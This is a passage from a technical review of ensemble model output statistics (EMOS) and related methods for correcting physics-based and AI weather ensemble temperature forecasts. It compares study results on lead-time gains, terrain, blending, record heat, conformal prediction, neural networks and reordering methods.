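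The second check can validly select the cold nights because it also conditions the forecast on the night being cold. Comparing ordinary scores on those nights alone is not valid, because it rewards forecasters who always predict extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with 10,000 simulated cases, comparing a forecaster who knows the true distribution with one who adds a constant bias of 2.5 to the same forecast.

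| Forecast | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| With added bias | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The biased forecast is nearly four times as bad overall but appears better when only extreme outcomes are scored. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A grower could examine all nights with a predicted frost risk above 30%, whether or not frost occurred. The threshold-weighted CRPS is a sound choice for comparing methods in the tail because it uses every night.

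## How much the correction improves physics-based and AI weather ensembles

At weather stations, EMOS has typically lowered the mean CRPS of physics-based temperature ensembles by between a fifth and a third. The reduction was 22% in both the German and the Pacific Northwest tests, and 25% and 35% for two ensembles in a Swiss test. EMOS also improves AI ensembles, but few tests have measured the improvement for temperature. The reduction for ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead was only 14% in a test against a gridded analysis (a weather centre's estimate of temperatures across its model grid). An analysis leaves out many of the local effects that a thermometer records, so EMOS has less to correct.

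### Two days of lead time

*Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson, 2015) describes a test on operational forecasts from January 2002 to March 2014 at about 4,000 stations worldwide. At the European stations, EMOS gained about two days of lead time for temperature. A corrected six-day forecast had about the same CRPS as a raw four-day forecast. Better models and observations typically gain ECMWF one day of lead time per decade, so the correction was equivalent to 10 to 20 years of development.

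Part of that gain came from reweighting the members. The 52-member ensemble in this test included ECMWF's separate high-resolution run, and EMOS gave that run its own weight, which was very high for the first few days. With only the 50 perturbed members, the gain at short lead times would probably be somewhat smaller.

EMOS significantly improved the CRPS at almost all stations for forecasts up to five days ahead. At longer lead times, the improvement was significant at fewer and fewer stations. At ten days, the CRPS still improved at most stations and worsened at only four.

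The correction helps less at longer lead times partly because a constant bias becomes small relative to the other errors. Suppose the forecasts for a station are on average 1 °C too warm at every lead time. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, removing the bias lowers the expected CRPS by 20%. If the standard deviation is 3 °C, as it might be after a week or more, removing the same bias lowers the score by only 5%. Ensemble spread also tends to be more realistic at long lead times, so it needs less correction.

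### Lowlands, valleys and mountain tops

In *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography*, Keller, Rajczak and colleagues (2020) tested EMOS at 290 Swiss stations with forecasts from January 2017 to October 2019. Their two physics-based ensembles were COSMO-E, a 21-member regional ensemble with a 2.2 km grid, and ECMWF's 51-member global ensemble, which then had an 18 km grid. They fitted EMOS separately for each station and lead time, using the latest 45 days. They corrected the raw forecasts for station height at 6 °C per kilometre before scoring them, so the gains below don't include the effect of that simple adjustment. The scores are mean CRPS in degrees for lead times up to five days.

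| Season | COSMO-E, raw | COSMO-E, EMOS | ECMWF, raw | ECMWF, EMOS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.64 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Summer | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Autumn | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.69 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Winter | 1.73 | 1.26 | 2.34 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| Whole year | 1.54 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.19 | 1.05 |

Over the year, EMOS lowered the CRPS by 25% for COSMO-E and 35% for the ECMWF ensemble. The paper gives 20% for ECMWF, but that figure compares the corrected ECMWF forecasts with raw COSMO-E. The raw ECMWF forecasts scored 19% worse than raw COSMO-E, but correcting both ensembles reduced the difference to 3%. Much of the disadvantage of a coarse grid comes from errors that recur at each station, which a local fit can remove.

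The improvement varied greatly with terrain. In lowland Zürich, both raw ensembles were already good and EMOS improved them only slightly. The ECMWF ensemble improved far more at Säntis, a mountain-top station at 2,501 m, where its raw CRPS was 3.17 °C even after the height adjustment. Forecasts for Adelboden, on a valley floor at 1,321 m, also improved a lot, but the corrected forecasts were still worse than those for Zürich and Säntis.

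EMOS only partly corrects the errors that occur when cold air collects on valley floors, because it applies the same coefficients on clear and cloudy nights. Even with both ensembles combined, a few valley stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 m had a winter CRPS above 2 °C.

Time of day mattered more than lead time over the five days. The ECMWF ensemble forecast temperatures that were too low at night and too high during the day, while COSMO-E did the opposite. Because each lead time had its own coefficients, EMOS could correct the night and the afternoon separately. A single set of coefficients for all hours would have averaged these errors and missed much of the benefit.

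To combine the ensembles, Keller and colleagues put both into one EMOS model:

μ = a + b₁ × (COSMO-E mean) + b₂ × (ECMWF mean)

σ² = c² + d₁² s₁² + d₂² s₂²

where s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads. The combined forecast scored about 9% better than corrected COSMO-E and 12% better than the corrected ECMWF ensemble. Valleys benefited most. At exposed stations on the northern slopes of the Alps, however, adding the ECMWF ensemble made the night forecasts significantly worse than corrected COSMO-E alone. Its terrain was too low there, so it cooled too much at night.

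### What has changed since those tests

Both sets of figures describe older ensembles. According to Kocsis and Baran, ECMWF's medium-range ensemble has had a grid of about 9 km since June 2023, and ECMWF upgraded both its physics-based and AI ensembles again on 12 May 2026. A finer grid represents mountains and coasts better, so the raw forecasts should now need less correction there.

Ensembles probably still need the correction. Richardson found that the percentage gain for five-day temperature forecasts was about the same in 2014 as in 2004, although the raw ensemble had improved considerably. In Switzerland, an ensemble with a 2.2 km grid still gained 25%. If grid size were the only difference between the two Swiss ensembles, a 9 km ensemble would gain between 25% and 35% in the same terrain.

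In the newest large station test of the 9 km ensemble, which covers wind, Kocsis and Baran found that the raw forecasts from autumn 2025 were still strongly underdispersed and that EMOS substantially lowered their CRPS. This supports correcting the current ensemble but does not measure the gain for temperature, so the two-day figure is best treated as a historical benchmark.

### Why AI ensembles still need correction

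An AI weather model learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over several hours, then repeats that step to reach longer lead times. An ensemble also needs a source of randomness. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a forecast and uses different noise for each member. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS also uses random noise to vary its members, and its developers trained it to minimise a form of the CRPS. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with learned components.

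Forecasts from AI models trained on the CRPS can still be miscalibrated at a station, because these models learn mainly from reanalyses, gridded reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model. The most widely used reanalysis, ECMWF's ERA5, has a grid spacing of about 31 km. An AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also reproduce its smoothed mountains and its biases, and the model's ensemble spread would leave out temperature differences within a grid box.

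Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, found that an AI ensemble's spread-error ratio for temperature averaged 0.92 against gridded ERA5 data and ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 at stations. The underdispersion at stations was mild, but they had trained that version of the model on station observations. An ensemble trained only on gridded data could easily be narrower.

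The dispersion of AI ensembles also differs between models. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its ensemble was too narrow between 24 and 200 hours ahead, while GenCast was mostly too wide, and attributes the difference to their training objectives. *Xaurora* (2026) corrected the spread of another AI ensemble by rescaling its members rather than by using EMOS. This improved the CRPS for temperature by up to 15%, with the largest gains at short lead times, when the raw members were closest together.

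### EMOS before and after blending

Many weather centres blend forecasts from several models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* tests whether EMOS improves an AI ensemble's forecasts at stations, and whether it works better before or after blending. The test used midnight temperatures at 112 stations around the UK. EMOS was applied to the AI ensemble AIFS-CRPS and to MOGREPS-G, the Met Office's global physics-based ensemble, separately for each station and lead time. The training data came from October 2024, and the test period was the following three months.

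EMOS improved the CRPS of both ensembles at every lead time, and the gains were similar. The paper shows the scores as graphs and gives no percentage for either gain. An equal-weight blend of the two ensembles was better when EMOS was applied to each one first. Applying EMOS again to the blend improved it further, especially at short lead times.

Even a blend of calibrated forecasts needs another correction. Suppose two calibrated forecasts each have a σ of 1.4 °C, and their means typically differ by 1 °C. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.5 °C, because the disagreement between the means adds to the width. But averaging cancels some errors, so the blended mean has a typical error of only 1.3 °C. The blend is therefore about 14% too wide, and a second EMOS fit can narrow it.

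EMOS would probably have improved the forecasts more with regular updates. The test used only 31 days of training data and kept the coefficients from October until the end of January, whereas a sliding training window would have followed the change of season. The results also cover only one winter and one hour of the day, so they do not show how well EMOS corrects an AI ensemble's afternoon temperatures in summer.

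Blending has a benefit of its own. With equal weights, the CRPS of a blend is

average of the two scores − ¼ ∫ (F₁(t) − F₂(t))² dt

where F₁ and F₂ are the two cumulative distributions. The second term is larger when the forecasts differ more, so a less accurate model can still help if its errors are different. In the study's two-day forecasts, where the more accurate model had 80% of the weight, this term lowered the score by about 12% for AIFS-CRPS blended with the Met Office's high-resolution UK ensemble. For AIFS-CRPS blended with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, it was about 9%. Those two share some behaviour because AIFS-CRPS learned from ERA5, which ECMWF produced with an earlier version of its physics-based model.

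An AI model can improve a blend without being an ensemble. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that adding a single AI forecast improved an Australian blend, even where that forecast was less accurate than the physics-based one.

In Kocsis and Baran's test of wind forecasts, the raw AIFS-CRPS ensemble had a CRPS about 4% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. After EMOS, the physics-based forecasts were significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. As with the two Swiss ensembles, correction removed much of the difference between the finer-grid and coarser-grid ensembles.

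### Record-breaking heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without EMOS, to two AI ensembles at all land points on a global grid in 2022. The AI ensembles are the operational version of GenCast and a newer Google model, FGN, also called WeatherNext 2. A record is a temperature above the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

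The study fitted Gaussian EMOS separately for each grid cell and lead time on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, with a yearly cycle in the equation for μ. To save time, it fitted the mean by least squares and the variance by regressing the squared errors on the ensemble variance, instead of minimising the CRPS. It used ECMWF's own analysis as the truth for both fitting and testing. The first four rows of the table are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last row covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

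| | ECMWF, raw | ECMWF, EMOS | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score, hottest 10% | – | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Improvement in Brier score, records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records divided by expected records | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

EMOS clearly improved the forecasts of extremes, but it overcorrected their predicted frequency. For every 100 records implied by the forecast probabilities, 148 occurred with the raw ensemble and 72 with EMOS. A heat warning system would therefore warn too rarely if it used the raw ensemble and too often if it used the corrected forecasts. The two AI ensembles predicted close to the right frequency without correction.

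The study suggests that the tails of the Gaussian are too heavy for record heat. That may explain much of the error, but probably not all of it, because the EMOS forecasts also predicted temperatures in the hottest 10% too often, and those are much less extreme than records. ECMWF upgraded its model between the training years and 2022, so the bias correction may have been out of date. Newer training data might have helped, as might a different distribution.

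EMOS did about as well as the AI ensembles on the share of record temperatures hotter than every ensemble member. But this measure counts only record-breaking cases, so it favours forecasts that are too wide or too warm. EMOS remained well behind both AI models on the Brier score, which also penalises false alarms. Its improvement for records was only 2% to 3% over Africa but matched that of the AI ensembles in South America.

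### Results depend on the reference data

The dataset used as the truth can reverse the ranking of these forecasts. ECMWF's analysis contained about 796,000 records for 2022 and ERA5 about 623,000, but only 317,000 were in both. When the study used ERA5 as the truth, EMOS coefficients fitted to ECMWF's analysis gave a CRPS no better than the raw ensemble's, but coefficients fitted to ERA5 gave a better CRPS than both GenCast and FGN.

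The 14% gain is therefore specific to the analysis that supplied the training data. EMOS corrects the difference between a forecast and one record of past temperatures, and that difference may not exist in another record. A grower who needs temperature forecasts for a weather station should fit the coefficients to that station's readings, even if a gridded dataset is longer and more complete.

The study also tested the forecasts at 5,778 stations. Compared with the raw ECMWF ensemble, FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of these AI ensembles, compared with at most 21% in the gridded test. The study did not fit EMOS to the station observations, so it does not show whether a corrected physics-based ensemble would match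 a corrected AI ensemble at a station.

### Conformal prediction as an alternative

Conformal prediction widens or narrows a forecast interval based on how often recent intervals missed the observed temperature. For a 90% interval, each miss widens later intervals nine times as much as each hit narrows them, so the adjustments balance only when one observation in ten falls outside its interval.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal prediction with EMOS on forecasts from GenCast, NeuralGCM and a version of AIFS-CRPS for 2022 to 2024, using ERA5 as the truth. Most of the raw 90% intervals for temperature five days ahead contained the ERA5 value less than 90% of the time. EMOS generally brought coverage closer to 90%, and conformal prediction brought the global average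 almost exactly to 90%. Coverage typically came within one percentage point of the target within days, and within a tenth of a point after about a month.

Asch and colleagues used the CRPS to check that conformal prediction had not improved coverage by making the intervals needlessly wide. Conformal prediction left the CRPS of the raw ensembles almost unchanged, so it made the intervals more trustworthy with little or no gain in overall accuracy. They do not report the average width of the intervals in degrees.

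The comparison put EMOS at a disadvantage because conformal prediction used a year of past errors, while EMOS used only the latest 30 days. Even if the Gaussian assumption is correct, a regression with constant σ fitted by maximum likelihood to 30 independent cases gives 90% intervals that contain about 86% of new observations. The AIFS forecasts started twice a week, so 30 calendar days included about nine of them. With ten cases, the expected coverage is 78%. EMOS fitted to a full year might have come much closer to the target.

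This version of conformal prediction also cannot correct a forecast's bias at a station, because it widens the interval by the same amount at both ends. Suppose the forecasts for a frost hollow are 1 °C too warm and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. A 90% interval would be 4.6 °C wide if the bias were removed, but must be 5.6 °C wide if centred on the biased forecast. Nearly all the misses would then be temperatures below the interval, which matter most to a grower.

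Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over the long run, but not for any particular kind of weather. On days in the hottest 5% for the place and date, it improved the coverage for temperature but did not bring it to 90%. Users who need the probability of frost need a full distribution, which requires adjusting many intervals separately.

A forecaster can combine EMOS with conformal prediction, because conformal prediction works with intervals from any source. EMOS would first correct the bias and relate the interval width to the ensemble spread. Conformal prediction would then adjust the intervals if their coverage began to drift. This should be most useful after a model upgrade, when the fitted σ may no longer be right.

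## What the ensemble mean and spread leave out

EMOS uses only the mean and spread of each ensemble's temperature forecasts. It therefore ignores the shape of the ensemble, such as a split into two groups, and everything the members predict about cloud, wind and humidity. It also doesn't use the errors of the last few days, and it treats each place and time separately.

Leaving out the other weather variables worsens the forecast most. Adding them lowered the mean CRPS of two-day forecasts in Germany by 11% to 13%. In other tests, adding recent errors lowered the CRPS by up to 4%, and adding the shape of the ensemble lowered it by up to 3%. Links between places and times don't change the score at any single place, but they matter for forecasts that cover several places at once.

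### When the members form two groups

Suppose half the members forecast −2 °C for the valley station and half forecast 4 °C, perhaps because the sky clears in half the runs and stays cloudy in the rest. The ensemble mean is 1 °C and the spread is 3 °C. With the coefficients from the frost example, EMOS gives a Gaussian with μ = 0.35 °C and σ = 2.5 °C. It would give the same forecast for a single-peaked ensemble with the same mean and spread. The density is highest at 0.35 °C, and 56% of the probability lies between −1 and 3 °C, where the ensemble has no members.

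Suppose the ensemble is right about the two outcomes, and the temperature will scatter around either −2 °C or 4 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The table compares this true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Event | True probability | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5 °C | 0.07% | 2.9% |
| Below 0 °C | 49% | 38% |
| Between 0 and 2 °C | 2% | 25% |

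Some of these probabilities are badly wrong, yet the expected CRPS is only 5% worse, at 1.88 instead of 1.78. If one night in 20 were like this and the rest were ordinary, with an expected CRPS of 0.79, the mean CRPS over all nights would be about 0.6% worse. A method that used the shape of the ensemble perfectly might therefore improve the mean CRPS very little, even if it helped a grower a great deal on a few nights.

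Local errors also blur the groups. Two equal Gaussians have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the errors at a station have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, the two groups of members must differ by more than 2.8 °C for the distribution of the temperature itself to have two peaks.

### Networks that use every member

Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, tested whether the full ensemble contains useful information beyond its summary statistics. Their networks take every member as input, and the order of the members does not affect the forecast. One design, an encoder-decoder, passes each member through the same small network, pools the results, and converts them into a forecast distribution. The other, a set transformer, compares the members with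 one another before pooling, so it can respond more directly to how they are grouped.

Each design came in two versions, one producing a logistic distribution, which always has a single peak, and the other a flexible curve that can have several. For comparison, Höhlein and colleagues trained networks that received only the mean and spread of the temperature forecasts and the means of the other variables. Their version of EMOS used a logistic distribution and separate coefficients for each station and month.

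The data covered 117 stations in central Europe. All the methods were trained on 11-member ECMWF reforecasts. The tests used 11-member reforecasts for 2013 to 2016 and 51-member forecasts for 2017 and 2018. The table gives the mean CRPS in degrees, using the best network of each kind.

| Forecast | 11 members, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | 51 members, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
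| Raw ensemble | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| EMOS | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Networks given summaries | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Networks given every member | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

Using every ensemble member improved the score by 3% at best, for one-day forecasts from 51 members, and by about 1% or less at longer lead times. It gave no improvement for wind gusts at 175 German stations. Allowing the forecast distribution to have several peaks also made no difference. For temperature, the flexible curves scored within 0.01 of the logistic distributions when both came from the same design and used every member.

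Unlike EMOS, the networks also used weather variables other than temperature, so the much larger gap between EMOS and the networks does not measure the value of the ensemble's shape.

Höhlein and colleagues then tested which details of the ensemble mattered. They swapped the forecasts of one variable between dates and measured how much the score worsened. Next they swapped forecasts only between dates with a similar ensemble mean, which preserves the mean but scrambles everything else. Preserving the mean restored nearly all the lost accuracy for most variables other than temperature, but not for temperature itself, at least in forecasts one day ahead. The mean came closer to being sufficient at longer lead times.

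The networks' loss of accuracy in these tests does not show that they relied on the shape of the temperature ensemble, because each test preserved only one statistic, such as the mean, the standard deviation or the skewness. A network that used only the mean and spread would also have lost accuracy whenever a test scrambled one of them.

Höhlein and colleagues called the similar scores "baffling" and suggested several explanations. There may have been too few past cases to learn from, or too few members to show the shape of the distribution reliably. If a cold outcome has a true chance of one half, an ensemble of 11 will have between 3 and 8 cold members in 93% of cases. The weather model may also fail to produce meaningful detail beyond the mean and spread. Höhlein and colleagues proposed experiments with simple artificial systems to separate these explanations. The scores are probably also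 similar partly because the CRPS is not very sensitive to shape, although they reported similar results for extreme events.

### Cloud, radiation and other variables

Information about other weather variables, such as cloud cover, is much more valuable. In the frost hollow, forecasts are 3 °C too warm on clear nights only, so local EMOS lowers every forecast by 1.5 °C. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, EMOS has to raise σ to about 2.15 °C to cover both kinds of night. When the ensemble mean is 3 °C, it gives a 24% chance of frost on clear and cloudy nights alike. The correct probabilities are 50% on a clear night and 1.6% on a cloudy one.

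A single extra term would fix this:

μ = a + b × (ensemble mean) + e × (forecast cloud cover)

Here cloud cover runs from 0 to 1 and the coefficient e would be 3 °C. If the cloud forecasts were perfect, the expected CRPS would fall by about a third, from 1.17 to 0.79. Real cloud forecasts are often wrong, and few stations have such a strong contrast, so the usual gain is smaller.

Rasp and Lerch measured the gain in their German test by giving several methods the ensemble means and spreads of 17 other weather variables. The table shows the mean CRPS for two-day forecasts.

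| Method | Trained on one year | Trained on nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Local EMOS | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Local EMOS with boosting | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Local quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Linear network with other variables and station information | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Hidden-layer network with other variables | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hidden-layer network with other variables and station information | 0.82 | 0.78 |

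With dozens of predictors added directly, EMOS would fit much of the noise in the training data. Boosting avoids this by building the equations gradually. All the coefficients start at zero, and at each step the algorithm finds the predictor that would improve the fit most and changes its coefficient slightly. Stopping early leaves the least useful predictors with coefficients of zero.

A quantile regression forest uses decision trees to find past days with similar forecasts and builds its probabilities from the temperatures observed on those days. It cannot forecast a temperature outside the range of its training data, which may explain why it did worse than EMOS when trained on one year of data but nearly as well as boosting when trained on nine.

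The networks pool all the stations, so they need an input that distinguishes one station from another. Rasp and Lerch used station embeddings, the pair of learned numbers for each station described earlier. In a linear network, these numbers can only shift μ and σ, and every station responds to cloud in the same way. A hidden layer lets the response differ between a hollow and a hilltop. This flexibility probably accounts for much of the improvement from 0.87 to 0.78, since boosting reached 0.80 with linear equations fitted separately at each station.

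Rasp and Lerch shuffled the inputs one at a time to find out which mattered. In the linear network without station embeddings, the most important were the mean temperature forecast and the heights of the station and the model's grid point. Solar radiation at the surface and humidity about 1.5 km up came next. They suspect that the networks used this humidity as a proxy for cloud, rather than using the cloud cover forecast. Cloud and radiation help because they control how fast the ground warms by day and cools at night, and forecast errors at a station often depend on both.

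Some of the gain over local EMOS comes from information about the season rather than the day's weather. Solar radiation varies with the seasons, while the EMOS in the table used the same coefficients all year. Compared with the seasonal EMOS fit, which scored 0.88, boosting was 9% better and the best network 11% better.

The advantage shrinks as the lead time grows. In the test by Höhlein and colleagues with 11 ensemble members, networks given summaries beat EMOS by 18% one day ahead, 10% three days ahead and 5% five days ahead. Noise in the EMOS coefficients explains little of the gap, because each fit used about 270 cases, which keeps the extra error to about half a per cent. Local effects, such as cold air in a valley, cause most of the error in a one-day forecast, and other variables help to predict them. By day five, errors in the large-scale weather matter more, and cloud forecasts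 are less accurate.

### How much the spread contains

Even the spread that EMOS uses is a weak guide to the day's uncertainty. In the German data, Rasp and Lerch found a correlation of only 0.15 between the raw spread and the forecast error. Correction almost doubled the average spread, but the corrected spreads correlated at just 0.39 with the raw ones. They concluded that the correction mostly added a constant, which in EMOS corresponds to a large c and a small d.

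A correlation of 0.15 is slightly better than it looks, because single errors vary a lot by chance. Even a forecaster who knew σ exactly would see only a modest correlation between σ and the size of the error. For Gaussian errors, the standard deviation of the absolute error is 76% of its mean, so straight-line predictions of the absolute error from the spread will vary by about 0.15 × 76%, or 11%, around their average.

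If accounting for a 20% variation in σ improves the mean CRPS by 1%, accounting for an 11% variation improves it by only about 0.3%. This agrees with Jewson's finding at Heathrow that the spread hardly improved the forecasts. The German figure pools all stations and seasons, so the spread may be more useful at some stations, but changing the link can't add information that the spread doesn't contain.

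### Errors that persist from day to day

A forecast that was too warm yesterday is more likely to be too warm today, for example because snow missing from the model is still on the ground. EMOS treats each day's error as unrelated to the previous day's. An autoregressive model uses past errors to adjust the next forecast.

The best version in tests by Jobst and colleagues works with standardised errors, z = (y − μ)/σ. If it used only the previous day, the adjusted mean would be

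μ + σ × τ × (yesterday's z)

where the coefficient τ measures how strongly errors persist. The fitted models most often used the previous two days.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and last night was 2 °C colder than forecast at the valley station. If σ is 1.4 °C on both nights, tonight's mean falls by 0.6 °C, from 1.3 to 0.7 °C, and the chance of frost rises from 18% to 31%. The adjustment to a forecast two days ahead is less than 0.2 °C, because the model first has to predict the error of the day in between, which is still unknown.

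Jobst and colleagues trained their models on data from 2015 to 2019 and tested them on 2020, using forecasts one to five days ahead at 283 German stations. Two methods in the table used sliding windows of recent days for training instead.

| Method | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.165 |
| EMOS, latest 30 days | 1.007 |
| Members adjusted for recent errors, latest 120 days | 0.943 |
| Seasonal EMOS, five years | 0.908 |
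| Seasonal EMOS with past errors | 0.902 |
| The same, with σ also following the size of recent errors | 0.902 |
| Seasonal EMOS with standardised past errors | 0.890 |

The best model scored 12% better than EMOS with a 30-day window, but about 85% of that gain came from seasonal coefficients and a longer record. Using past errors improved on seasonal EMOS by 4% one day ahead, 3% at two days, 2% at three and 1% at four and five. The one-day gain is about what a correlation of just under 0.3 between errors on successive days would produce. Individual stations gained up to 5%, especially in the mountains.

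Large errors also tended to follow large errors. Jobst and colleagues found this pattern in the one-day forecasts at about four in five stations. The model in the second-last row used it to adjust σ each day, but the average CRPS did not change. The pattern shows that uncertainty does vary at these stations, so equal predictability from day to day cannot by itself explain why the spread is of little use.

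Errors within a single forecast are more closely related than errors on successive days. In *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019) used this relationship to update EMOS forecasts every hour at 150 sites in the UK and Ireland. Their forecasts came from a 12-member Met Office ensemble that ran four times a day and reached 36 hours ahead. For each pair of lead times, they fitted a straight line that predicts the later error from the earlier one. When a new observation arrived, they used these lines to shift the mean for the hours ahead.

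In the best case, an update one hour before the forecast time reduced the root-mean-square error of a 32-hour-old forecast by more than 40%. The benefit usually faded quickly. At Heathrow, an update made in the early evening had little effect beyond about five hours, though errors in the early morning were predictable from much further ahead. For a couple of hours after most new model runs, the updated old forecast was better than the new one.

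Schuhen and colleagues changed only the mean and kept the σ from EMOS, so the updated forecasts were slightly too wide, and 87% of observations fell inside intervals that should have contained 85%. The method needs a thermometer that reports hourly, which many growers have.

### Links between places and times

A separate EMOS fit for each station gives the right probabilities at each one but no information about how the stations vary together. Suppose two nearby orchards each have an 18% chance of frost. The chance of frost at both is 3% if their forecast errors are independent, but about 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A grower with one set of heaters for both orchards needs to know which figure is right. The same problem arises for a cold spell, which depends on the temperatures of several days in a row.

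The raw ensemble does contain this information, because each member is a complete weather forecast. A member that is cold at one orchard is usually cold at the other. Ensemble copula coupling transfers these links to the corrected forecasts in three steps:

1. At each place, take as many evenly spaced quantiles from the EMOS distribution as there are members.
2. Rank the raw members at each place from coldest to warmest.
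3. Give each member the quantile that has the same rank as its raw forecast.

In an example with four ensemble members and two stations, the EMOS distribution has a mean of 1.3 °C and a standard deviation of 1.4 °C in the valley, and a mean of 3.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.0 °C on the hilltop.

| Member | Raw valley (°C) | Raw hilltop (°C) | Ranks | Corrected valley (°C) | Corrected hilltop (°C) |
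|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4 and 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3 and 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Each station keeps the same four corrected values whatever their order, so reordering changes how values are paired across the stations but not the CRPS at either one. Using evenly spaced quantiles instead of random draws lowers the CRPS. At a station in Vienna, Flos and colleagues found that the CRPS was 4% higher with 17 random draws than with 17 quantiles.

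The benefit of reordering shows up only in joint checks of several quantities. Schefzik (2015), in *Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods*, tested one-day forecasts of temperature and wind speed at Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest on 3,983 days. He corrected temperature and wind speed together in each city, then compared samples with and without reordering between the cities. His rank histogram used the average rank of the six observed values. Its total deviation from flatness was 0.306 without reordering and between 0.07 and 0.09 with it.

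Without reordering, samples often combine a warm value in one city with a cold value in another. Their averages across the three cities therefore vary too little, and days that are cold in all three fall at the edge of the histogram too often.

Other measures changed much less. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, was 0.776 without reordering and 0.775 with it. Schefzik notes that this score can miss errors in correlation. The variogram score is more sensitive to them because it compares the differences between pairs of values in the forecasts with those in the observations. Reordering improved it by about 1%, from 2.471 to 2.44.

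For sequences of days, EMOS may improve on the raw ensemble only if its samples are reordered. Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, combined temperature forecasts for one to ten days ahead at 4,160 stations worldwide. Without reordering, EMOS samples did not beat the raw ensemble on the variogram score, even though EMOS had improved the forecasts for individual days at most stations. Reordering the samples by the ensemble's ranks gave the best score, and more elaborate versions of this method did not improve it significantly.

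Taking the ranks from the ensemble works only as well as the ensemble represents the links between temperatures. A model with a coarse grid may not separate a valley floor from the slopes above it. An alternative is to take the ranks from past observations, ideally from days with forecasts similar to today's. Flos and colleagues compared these approaches at three stations in one Austrian valley, using an ensemble with an 11 km grid. Ranks from the ensemble gave a variogram score 11% worse than ranks from similar days. However, the similar-day approach had an advantage in this test, because the four years of data included dates after the forecast.

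Flos and colleagues also proposed a method that needs only the last 30 days of data. It fits a formula for how the temperatures vary together, draws a sample from it, and uses the ranks of that sample. In the Austrian valley, its score was within about 1% of the score for the method based on similar days. With ECMWF forecasts of temperature and dew point at six Dutch stations, all three sources of ranks scored within 0.2% of each other.

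Reordering also can't produce more corrected members than raw ones if the ranks come from the ensemble, and it has no simple way to let the links between stations depend on other weather variables. In *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, Chen, Janke and colleagues (2024) avoid both limits by training a neural network to produce corrected temperatures for a whole set of stations in one step. They report significant improvements over reordering methods for temperature and wind in Germany, particularly in the links between stations.

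### The case for four coefficients

EMOS is a good deal less accurate than more complex methods at short lead times, but the clearest benefit of its simplicity is that it needs little data. With one year of training data, the quantile regression forest did worse than EMOS, and boosting achieved only half of its eventual gain. The best network did well with one year of data, but that year included about 181,000 cases from more than 500 stations. A grower with one thermometer and two months of readings can fit EMOS but can't reliably use any of the other methods.

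The German test showed that local EMOS also rarely fails at individual stations. Rasp and Lerch's networks scored better on average but did poorly at more stations, probably because a model shared by all stations can miss errors specific to one place. Locally fitted methods tended to beat the networks on coasts and at offshore sites, especially with only one year of training data. The problem was smaller with nine years of data.

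The four coefficients are easy to inspect. If the intercept *a* changes from −0.6 to −1.6 °C after a model upgrade, the forecaster can see that the model has become warmer at that station and check whether the model's terrain there has changed. Finding out why a neural network's forecast has changed takes experiments such as shuffling its inputs, and these give only a general explanation.

The linear equations in EMOS do not seem to be a weakness. When Rasp and Lerch gave a neural network only the mean and spread of the temperature forecasts, adding a hidden layer brought no improvement, so the EMOS equation for the mean was already about right for those two inputs.

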